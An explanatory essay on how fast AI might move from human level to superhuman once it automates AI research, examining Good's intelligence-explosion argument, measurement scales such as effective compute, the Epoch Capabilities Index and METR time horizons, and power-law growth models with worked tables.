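# Returns to intelligence and the speed of the transition from human-level to superhuman AI

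## Why a machine that can build its successor need not bring rapid progress

Takeoff means the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI far above human level. Researchers disagree widely about how long it would take. Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI systems do the work of improving AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Part of that process is under way, since AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that design, build and train their own successors with no person driving each step. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, according to the company, AI had not yet crossed that threshold. Scientific American quoted Anthropic as saying that recursive self-improvement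 "is not inevitable".

Progress may be slow even if an AI system can build a better one, because the pace depends on how much better each new system is and how long it takes to build.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for rapid progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

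Good's argument is sound as far as the second machine. If the first machine is better than people at everything, it is better at design, and its successor will be better than anything people could have made. But the definition doesn't settle how much better the successor will be or how soon it will arrive. A machine twice as good at design as its makers may face a design problem four times as hard. To conclude that an explosion will follow, Good must also assume that designers improve at least as fast as the next improvement gets harder.

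Good came closest to addressing this point when he called it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could also build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He gave no argument for the figure, and it covers only the first step above human level. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it was about when the first such machine would arrive, so its failure is no evidence about what would happen afterwards.

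The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument as a chain in which each AI creates a significantly more intelligent one. Its most crucial assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how this might fail. Beyond some point, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the chain would still design a better one, as Good supposed, but the gains would compound to only about 21%, however long the chain continued.

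Chalmers listed other ways for the thesis to fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be much better designers. He also pointed out that if a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, a defender of Good needs the thesis to hold only for those hundred steps. The dispute is therefore about a limited range of capability above the human level, and a ceiling far beyond that range would not matter.

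### Generations, generation times and gaps

A generation is one AI system in a series where each system helps build the next. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" to mean how long one cycle of research, training and deployment takes. The gap is the difference in capability between one generation and the next.

Suppose a laboratory rates its systems by how many research problems they solve in a week. System A solves 100. With A's help, the staff take twelve months to build system B, which solves 120. With B's help, they take nine months to build system C, which solves 144. The gap between successive systems grows from 20 problems to 24 if measured as a difference, but stays the same if measured as a ratio, since each system solves 1.2 times as many problems as the one before. A claim about gaps therefore means little unless it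 specifies the scale and whether the gap is a difference or a ratio. Chalmers saw that Good's argument has the same problem, because for any measure of intelligence on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails.

A wider gap can also come with slower progress. If the laboratory had spent eighteen months on C and reached 150 problems, the gap would have been wider, but progress would have been under two problems a month instead of nearly three. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that the growing effort needed to check each new system may lengthen it.

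Ord argues that large jumps in capability between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems. Rapid progress would also widen the capability gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

### Effort and resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as:

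rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines apply to making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If the designers become twice as capable and optimization power doubles, the rate of improvement stays the same when recalcitrance also doubles, and falls by a third when recalcitrance triples.

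The equation is true by definition, so a forecast depends on claims about how its two terms will change. Bostrom expected effort to rise, first because human-level AI would attract investment and later because the system would pass what he called the crossover, the point beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement. He thought recalcitrance might well fall. Researchers might find one last missing insight when everything else was ready, a project might buy far more hardware, or a human-level system might read the whole internet in a short time. He concluded that a takeoff of years or less was likely, but he did not rule out a slower one.

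The guide does not accept this argument, and it raises a good objection about the easy gains. A project would probably have used them before reaching human level, since exploiting them does not require a human-level system. This has happened with reading, as developers train large language models on vast amounts of web text long before the models match people at most work.

The guide also has an example of how weak feedback can be before the crossover. Suppose Google makes searching the web 10% faster, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company then saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Faster search does help Google improve search further, but the effect is too small to notice.

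To put numbers on Bostrom's fraction, researchers replace the numerator with research effort, meaning the human researchers, AI researchers and computing power devoted to improving AI. They usually measure the result of that effort by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Better training data and better algorithms both raise it, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses the term software progress instead. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory finds a method that reaches the old test score with a quarter of the computing power, and also doubles its stock of chips, its effective compute rises eightfold.

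*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses a toy model to illustrate Good's missing premise with numbers. A fixed stock of chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers, then four after the next doubling. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

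| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Improvement gets harder in both versions, so diminishing returns alone do not determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Each step takes longer than the last if it needs more than twice as many papers, and less time if it needs fewer than twice as many. The model is deliberately narrow. Its researchers become cheaper to run but never more intelligent, and they need no time to train a new system. If each doubling counts as a generation, the gap between successive generations is always a factor of two, and only the generation time changes.

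### How long counts as fast

In Bostrom's scheme, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Usage has since shifted towards shorter times. According to AISafety.info's introduction to the subject, even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries, so a takeoff that people now call slow may be one that Bostrom would have called moderate. Giving a duration in months or years is therefore safer than calling a takeoff fast or slow.

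A takeoff can be short without each generation coming faster than the one before. Ord gives the example of AI speeding up research tenfold once, with no further acceleration. Developers would then make a decade of ordinary progress every year. An estimate of the takeoff's duration must therefore account for both the pace of progress when AI reaches human level and whether that pace keeps rising.

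The speed of takeoff is also separate from its start date. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and takeoff lasts ten years, AI far above human level arrives in 2040. If human-level AI arrives in 2036 and takeoff lasts one year, AI far above human level arrives in 2037, and society has far less time to adjust between the two stages. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI considered early and late starts with slow and fast takeoffs, and said many at the company thought an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. Forecasters also treat timing and speed separately. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its members had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. That change alone implied nothing about how fast progress would be afterwards.

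The date when human-level AI arrives and the speed of progress afterward may still be correlated. OpenAI thought a slow takeoff was more likely if it started early, and a forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, bases its argument on the same link. One possible reason is that the earlier human-level AI arrives, the less computing power is immediately available to it.

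### Two expectations

On one view, each generation of AI will arrive sooner than the last and improve on it by more. Better systems do better research, and more efficient ones can run as more copies on the same chips, so each generation puts more effort into building the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of this view, called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Forethought holds that, if these returns are high enough, the first systems able to automate all AI research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with no new chips. AISafety.info cites chess and Go, where programs took only years to go from matching the best players to far surpassing them. This is good evidence that progress doesn't naturally stop at human level, but weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, because people designed the later programs.

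On the other view, associated with the hard intelligence hypothesis, successive generations of AI will come more slowly and differ less. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the harder ones that remain use up each new system's extra ability. The philosopher David Thorstad defends a similar view. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, yet exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is real evidence, but whether the gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord points out that chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The figures also track hardware, so they can't be used to determine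 how much progress a given amount of research produces.

Choosing between these expectations, or finding a place between them, takes a series of steps:

1. Choose a scale of capability, and mark on it both human level and the level that counts as far above it.
2. Take a rule for how the rate of improvement depends on the capability already reached, and work out the generation times and gaps that follow.
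3. Judge whether improvement becomes much harder above human level.
4. Estimate from past progress how much algorithmic efficiency a given increase in research effort has bought.
5. Estimate how much a better model speeds up research.
6. Allow for inputs that do not grow with intelligence, such as a fixed stock of chips for running experiments.
7. Allow for the time that developers need to build each generation, however good their ideas.
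8. Put these quantities into a full model and run it to get a duration.
9. Check the duration against past transitions and against the pace of recent model releases.

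## Choosing a scale and marking human level and superhuman on it

Whether research has diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure its results. In chess, for example, the Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is rated d points higher, that player's expected score is 10^(d/400) times the opponent's, counting a win as one and a draw as half. A 400-point lead gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead gives 100 to 1. Elo is therefore a logarithmic measure of playing strength, if strength means this ratio against a fixed opponent.

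Suppose a chess program gains 200 Elo points with every new version.

| Version | Elo lead over version 1 | Odds against version 1 | Share of the score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 4 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The last three columns describe the same games. Progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, while the gains in the share of the score shrink from 26 percentage points to 2. If every version took the same effort, a researcher could correctly report constant returns in Elo, increasing returns in odds or diminishing returns in the share of the score. Measured in Elo, the program improves at the same rate however strong it already is, but measured in odds, its rate of improvement is proportional to its current strength.

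No scale is the correct one. To study takeoff, researchers need to know how much a step on a scale changes the pace of further research, and they have to find that out separately for each scale.

### Effective compute

Many models of takeoff measure progress in effective compute, usually in units of a factor of ten. A system one unit higher performs as well as one that developers could have built with the old methods and ten times the computing power.

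Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three annual growth rates:

- 1.5 for computing power per dollar, a rate that has held for about six decades
- 2.5 for spending on hardware, the average over the past decade
- 3 for algorithmic efficiency

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The two hardware rates multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth in the computing power developers use for their largest training runs. The efficiency rate comes partly from image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading system in 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. Studies of language models give similar or higher rates but cover a shorter period.

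Small differences in these rates compound quickly. At a tenfold annual rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 billion in ten years, and the unrounded rate of 11.25 gives about three times as much. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has recently grown sixfold a year. Effective compute would then grow 22.5-fold a year, and after a decade it would be more than 3,000 times higher than at their tenfold rate.

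Spending growth, by contrast, may slow, since at 2.5-fold a year spending would rise about 9,500-fold in a decade. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and software would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year. The tenfold rate also comes from a period when funding and the number of researchers were growing quickly, so we can't use it to estimate how much progress a fixed amount of research would produce.

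The main weakness of effective compute is that it measures what goes into a system, not what the system can do. Genewein and colleagues think the relationship between the two could take either of two forms, or anything in between. In one, every equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, so exponential growth in compute brings only linear growth in ability. In the other, ability rises in proportion to effective compute, so it grows exponentially too.

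Modellers accept this weakness because efficiency is much easier to define than intelligence. Ord points out that a model of rising efficiency is really a model of a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do the work of more and more researchers. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

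The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures performance directly, by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. An early model and a recent one may have no useful test in common, but intermediate models link them. The method uses those overlaps to place every model and every benchmark on one line:

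score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

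The formula closely resembles Elo, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The ratio of right to wrong answers is e^(α × (C − D)), so equal gains in capability multiply that ratio by the same factor. Steady progress on the index therefore makes the ratio grow exponentially, while raw scores level off as a benchmark becomes easy.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Ratios of scores are meaningless on this scale, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet just because its score is 15% higher.

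A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They also suspect that the method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. The choice of tests can also affect how fast progress appears to be. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability, including ECI, accelerated around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are hard to verify.

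### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, time. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds, and another, making a financial program run much faster, takes eight hours.

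The researchers paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. They then ran each AI system several times on every task and fitted a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how long tasks take people, not AI systems, which usually finish several times faster.

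Progress on this scale is usually given as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over much of that period, capability rose steadily on the scale behind ECI, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues found a close fit between capability on that scale and the logarithm of the horizon. By their formula, 0.55 units correspond to a horizon 7.6 times as long. As in the chess example, AI progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other.

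However, some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling is an equal step in difficulty. They found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

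The time horizons also depend on whom METR times. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code. If METR had timed people who knew the material well, every horizon would be shorter.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of 228 tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days for the old set. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had times measured on people, and the other times were estimated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The statistical method also matters more as models pass nearly all the tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%,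 while those of earlier models changed less.

In November, METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

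Horizons measured on benchmarks may be far longer than horizons on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap doesn't prove METR's measurements wrong, because the companies' tasks are different and messier, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a system with a one-week horizon on benchmarks can do a week of a researcher's job.

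### How a horizon can become infinite

Kwa and colleagues remark that a future AI with general human abilities could technically have an infinite time horizon. METR's curve shows how. It has the form:

log of the odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length in minutes)

Here a sets how well the system does on one-minute tasks, and b sets how much worse it does each time task length doubles. The horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. A system with a = 2 succeeds at 88% of one-minute tasks. If b is 0.5, its horizon is 16 minutes. If b falls to 0.25, the horizon rises to just over four hours, and at 0.125 it exceeds a thousand hours. If b reaches zero, the horizon is infinite because the success rate never falls to 50%, but the system still fails about one task in eight at every length.

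For this reason, a rapidly rising horizon doesn't necessarily mean an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so it prefers to project that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. This is a reasonable way to forecast horizons, but part of the acceleration would come from the scale itself.

An infinite horizon also wouldn't show that a system has abilities the tasks don't test. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, but quickly does others that would take people extremely long. A system could also have an infinite horizon on well-specified programming tasks and still have poor judgment about which research is worth doing. When models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November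 tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The scale also can't measure much above human level, because a task that no person can complete has no human completion time.

### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Dates and durations are the same on every scale. If a laboratory releases one system in January and a better one in July, the interval is six months whether the improvement is measured as 5 ECI points or two doublings of the horizon. But even when two scales rank systems in the same order, switching between them can change whether gaps are widening, whether progress is accelerating and whether returns are diminishing.

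Some findings about rates don't depend on the size of the scale's unit. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast advances at the frontier erode demand for an existing AI model. It multiplies the effect of one unit of capability on demand by the number of units the frontier gains each year, so the units cancel out. Replacing the paper's own capability measure with ECI changed the result by only about 3%, partly because the relationship between the two measures is close to linear. Replacing Elo with odds could have changed the result a great deal, because it stretches one end of the scale far more than the other.

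Some errors have little effect on doubling times for a similar reason. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on METR's tasks. A systematic error in those times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grew with task length could change the doubling time more, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error.

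Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is more robust to a change of scale than ordinary acceleration is. If odds became infinite on a certain day, Elo would too, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. The share of the score, which can't exceed 100%, would level off.

A takeoff's length is the time between the system that marks its start and the one that marks its end, so it doesn't depend on the scale once those systems are chosen. The remaining problem is how to choose them.

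### Where human level ends and superhuman begins

Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must do better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and an ASI would reliably outperform them in at most about a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and with no fixed date the experts could in principle build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

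They also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people no longer improves its results. They rejected it, partly because people assisted by advanced AI might still improve the results long after the AI had far surpassed them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares AI with individuals instead. One of its milestones is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, when the gap between the AI and the best people is twice the gap between the best people and the median professional. A system could pass this threshold and still fall well short of DeepMind's if tens of thousands of experts together can do things no individual could.

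"Twice the gap" means little without a scale. Suppose the median professional chess player is rated 2,500 and the best 2,800. In Elo, the gap is 300 points, so the superhuman mark, twice that gap above the best player, is 3,400. In odds against the median professional, the best player scores 5.6 and the median 1. The gap is then 4.6 and the superhuman mark is 14.9, which corresponds to an Elo rating of about 2,970. DeepMind's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that the AI beat the group, but nobody could run the comparison.

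Both definitions require superhuman performance at virtually all tasks, so the date AI meets them depends on its weakest important abilities. Today's AI abilities are very uneven. Genewein and colleagues point to an AI-assisted proof about the equations of fluid flow, while METR found that models could not design a useful evaluation. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already. A forecaster who starts measuring when AI surpasses people at research, without waiting for its weaker abilities to catch up, will measure a different transition.

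### How the upper mark changes the duration

Nobody knows how much effective compute separates human level from any of these upper marks. The distance to DeepMind's mark depends partly on whether more copies of an AI can substitute for better ideas. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of copies working together. To match 30,000 experts in a tenth of the time, a developer would need 300,000 expert-level copies working at human speed, if the work divided perfectly. A developer with enough chips might be able to run that many as soon as the first one existed. But if some problems require deeper thinking than an expert is capable of, no number of expert-level copies would be enough.

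The table below shows the effect of moving the mark, using invented distances. In it, the first tenfold increase in effective compute above human level takes one year, in line with DeepMind's estimate. Progress then either continues at the same pace, speeds up or slows down.

| Upper mark | Tenfold increases needed | Each takes a year | Each takes 25% less time than the last | Each takes 25% more time than the last |
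|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the best individuals | 2 | 2 years | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Far above the best individuals | 4 | 4 years | 2.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Above large organisations | 8 | 8 years | 3.6 years | 19.8 years |

If progress is steady, moving the mark for superintelligence from the best individuals to large organisations makes the transition four times as long. If progress speeds up, the same change only doubles the transition, and even a mark a hundred steps away would take less than four years to reach. If progress slows down, it lengthens the transition from just over two years to about twenty. The definition of superintelligence therefore matters most to people who expect a slowdown, whose forecasts could differ by more than a decade even if they agreed completely about how AI will progress.

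## Turning a growth rule into generation times and gaps

Forecasters usually start from a growth rule, which relates the rate of improvement to the capability already reached. They work out generation times and gaps from this rule rather than assuming outright that each step of progress takes 25% less or more time than the last.

### The hard intelligence hypothesis

According to the hard intelligence hypothesis, the growth rule has sublinear returns, so doubling the resources used to increase intelligence produces less than twice the improvement. Those resources include intelligence itself, because AI systems use theirs to design their successors. Given the same time and equipment, a system twice as intelligent as another would therefore make less than twice the improvement.

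People who hold this view expect generation times to lengthen and gaps to narrow. An early system might need one month to build a successor 50 units more intelligent than itself, while a later one might need six months for a gain of only 20 units. AI would eventually get far above human level, but this would take longer than getting to human level from just below it. By the same reasoning, takeoff would be fast if generation times shortened or gaps widened.

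Some of these expectations don't follow mathematically from sublinear returns. The hypothesis itself is an intuition that mathematics can't prove or disprove.

### How long a thousandfold increase takes

Many models of takeoff use a power law:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is capability, measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as algorithmic efficiency. The left side is the rate at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. A system twice as capable improves 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5.

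Doubling A from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of doubling it from 1 to 2, but progress is 2^p times as fast at each corresponding point. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the first. The same ratio holds between each later doubling and the one before it, so p and the length of the first doubling determine the length of all the others. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and adds up the time for ten doublings, which make A about 1,000 times as large.

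| Growth exponent p | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half as long | 17 hours | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 16 days | 40 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0 | Twice as long | 512 years | 1,023 years |

All five cases look alike during the first year. By the tenth doubling, even small departures from p = 1 have a noticeable effect, since the total time is 7.5 years at p = 1.1 and 14 years at p = 0.9. These exponents are close to those implied by the 25% figures above, which are p = 1.12 if each tenfold step takes 25% less time than the last and p = 0.90 if each takes 25% more.

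The duration depends on k as well as the exponent. If k were ten times as large, every entry in the last two columns would shrink to a tenth. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but a takeoff whose first doubling takes one month would still complete ten doublings in a little over six years. Steady progress with a doubling every 12 months would take ten years. Automating research might raise k sharply at the start, so a forecaster can expect both diminishing returns and a takeoff of a few years.

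### Whether sublinear returns make gaps narrow

Under the power law, returns are sublinear when p is below 1. In the next table, a generation is one year's progress, capability starts at 1, and k is set so that the first year always brings a gain of 1. Each entry gives the gap as a difference, with the percentage increase in brackets.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
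| 2 | 1.34 (67%) | 1.00 (50%) | 0.65 (32%) |
| 3 | 1.69 (50%) | 1.00 (33%) | 0.52 (20%) |
| 4 | 2.03 (40%) | 1.00 (25%) | 0.44 (14%) |
| 5 | 2.37 (34%) | 1.00 (20%) | 0.39 (11%) |

Percentage gains shrink in every column, but absolute gains shrink only in the last one, where p is below 0 and a more capable system makes slower progress than a less capable one. When p is between 0 and 1, the absolute gain grows each year even though returns are sublinear.

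The same problem affects generation times, because whether they shrink or grow can depend on how a generation is defined. Suppose a developer releases a new system each time capability has risen by a fixed number of units. At p = 0.5, the releases come closer together, because more capable systems cover the same distance faster. If the developer instead waits for capability to double before each release, the releases get further apart.

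Supporters of the hypothesis measure gaps in units, as in the fall from 50 to 20. Gaps measured this way narrow only if p is below 0, which is a much stronger claim than sublinear returns. If p is between 0 and 1, the hypothesis holds only for gaps measured as ratios.

Whether people expect the stretch beyond human level to take longer than the one before it also depends on how they measure distance. If human level is 1 and p is 0.5, the doubling from 1 to 2 takes 41% longer than the doubling from 0.5 to 1. But a gain of half a unit, from 1 to 1.5, takes 23% less time than the same gain from 0.5 to 1.

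### Shorter generation times or wider gaps alone

The hypothesis also treats shorter generation times and wider gaps as each sufficient for a fast takeoff. Neither is, as two simple cases show.

In one case, a laboratory releases a new system every year, and each gap in capability is one unit wider than the last. Capability rises from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. The gaps widen without limit, but capability grows only in proportion to the square of time, as it does when p is 0.5, so a 1,000-fold increase takes 45 years.

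In the other, every gap is one unit. The first generation takes a full year, and later ones take a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on. After the first few generations, capability grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. A 1,000-fold increase takes seven and a half years, and by then a new system arrives every nine hours. Capability still takes about eight months to double, because each of those systems is only about 0.1% better than the last. If the gaps shrank in the same proportion as the generation times, capability would rise by one unit a year, however often new systems arrived.

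If generation times can't fall towards zero, working in separate generations also limits how explosive growth can become. The power law, which treats growth as smooth, leaves out this limit.

### Jones's law

The power law combines two effects in the single number p. More capable AI supplies more research, and research gets harder as it advances. A rule from the economics of innovation separates them. Ord traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995:

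dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ allows for duplication. When more people work at once, some pursue the same ideas or spend time coordinating. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.7, they make progress only 1.6 times as fast.

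The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each can raise efficiency only once. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by 29%.

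With a fixed number of human researchers, Jones's law is a power law with p = 1 − β. Because β is positive, p is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the long record of exponential growth in technology to exponential population growth, which had supplied more and more researchers.

AI could supply that growth in labour itself. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is L = C × A, where C is the stock of computing power that runs them and A is their efficiency. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

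dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With the chips fixed, the factors multiplying A are constant, and we can write them together as k. The growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Extra researchers raise it by λ and harder problems lower it by β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

### Returns to research and the growth exponent

Economists usually express the same condition as a ratio. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli derives this ratio by integrating Jones's law over time. Without duplication, A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research, so doubling research produces 1/β doublings of efficiency. Duplication reduces this to λ/β if research effort grows at a steady percentage rate.

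A case without duplication shows why the threshold is 1. Suppose AI researchers have written 100 papers in total, and r is 2. By the time they have written 200, efficiency has doubled twice, so the same chips can run four times as many researchers. Doubling the total again takes another 200 papers, twice as many as before, but four times as many researchers can write them in half the time. If r is 1, the number of researchers only doubles, and the next doubling of the total takes as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the number of researchers rises 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 41% longer.

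The same law holds in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed multiple of the number of papers the previous doubling took. If that multiple is 3, r is 0.63 and p is 0.42. If it is 1.5, r is 1.71 and p is 1.42.

The two numbers are linked by an identity that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use in their analysis of explosive growth:

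p − 1 = λ − β = β × (r − 1)

So r and p are always on the same side of 1. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. But the same r can go with very different values of p. The last column below again assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r | p | Ten doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 62 months |
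| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 90 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 75 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1,023 years |

In the first three rows r is 2, yet the slowest case takes more than twice as long as the fastest. A forecaster can tell from an estimate of r alone whether progress speeds up after full automation, but also needs β and the length of the first doubling to calculate how long takeoff lasts.

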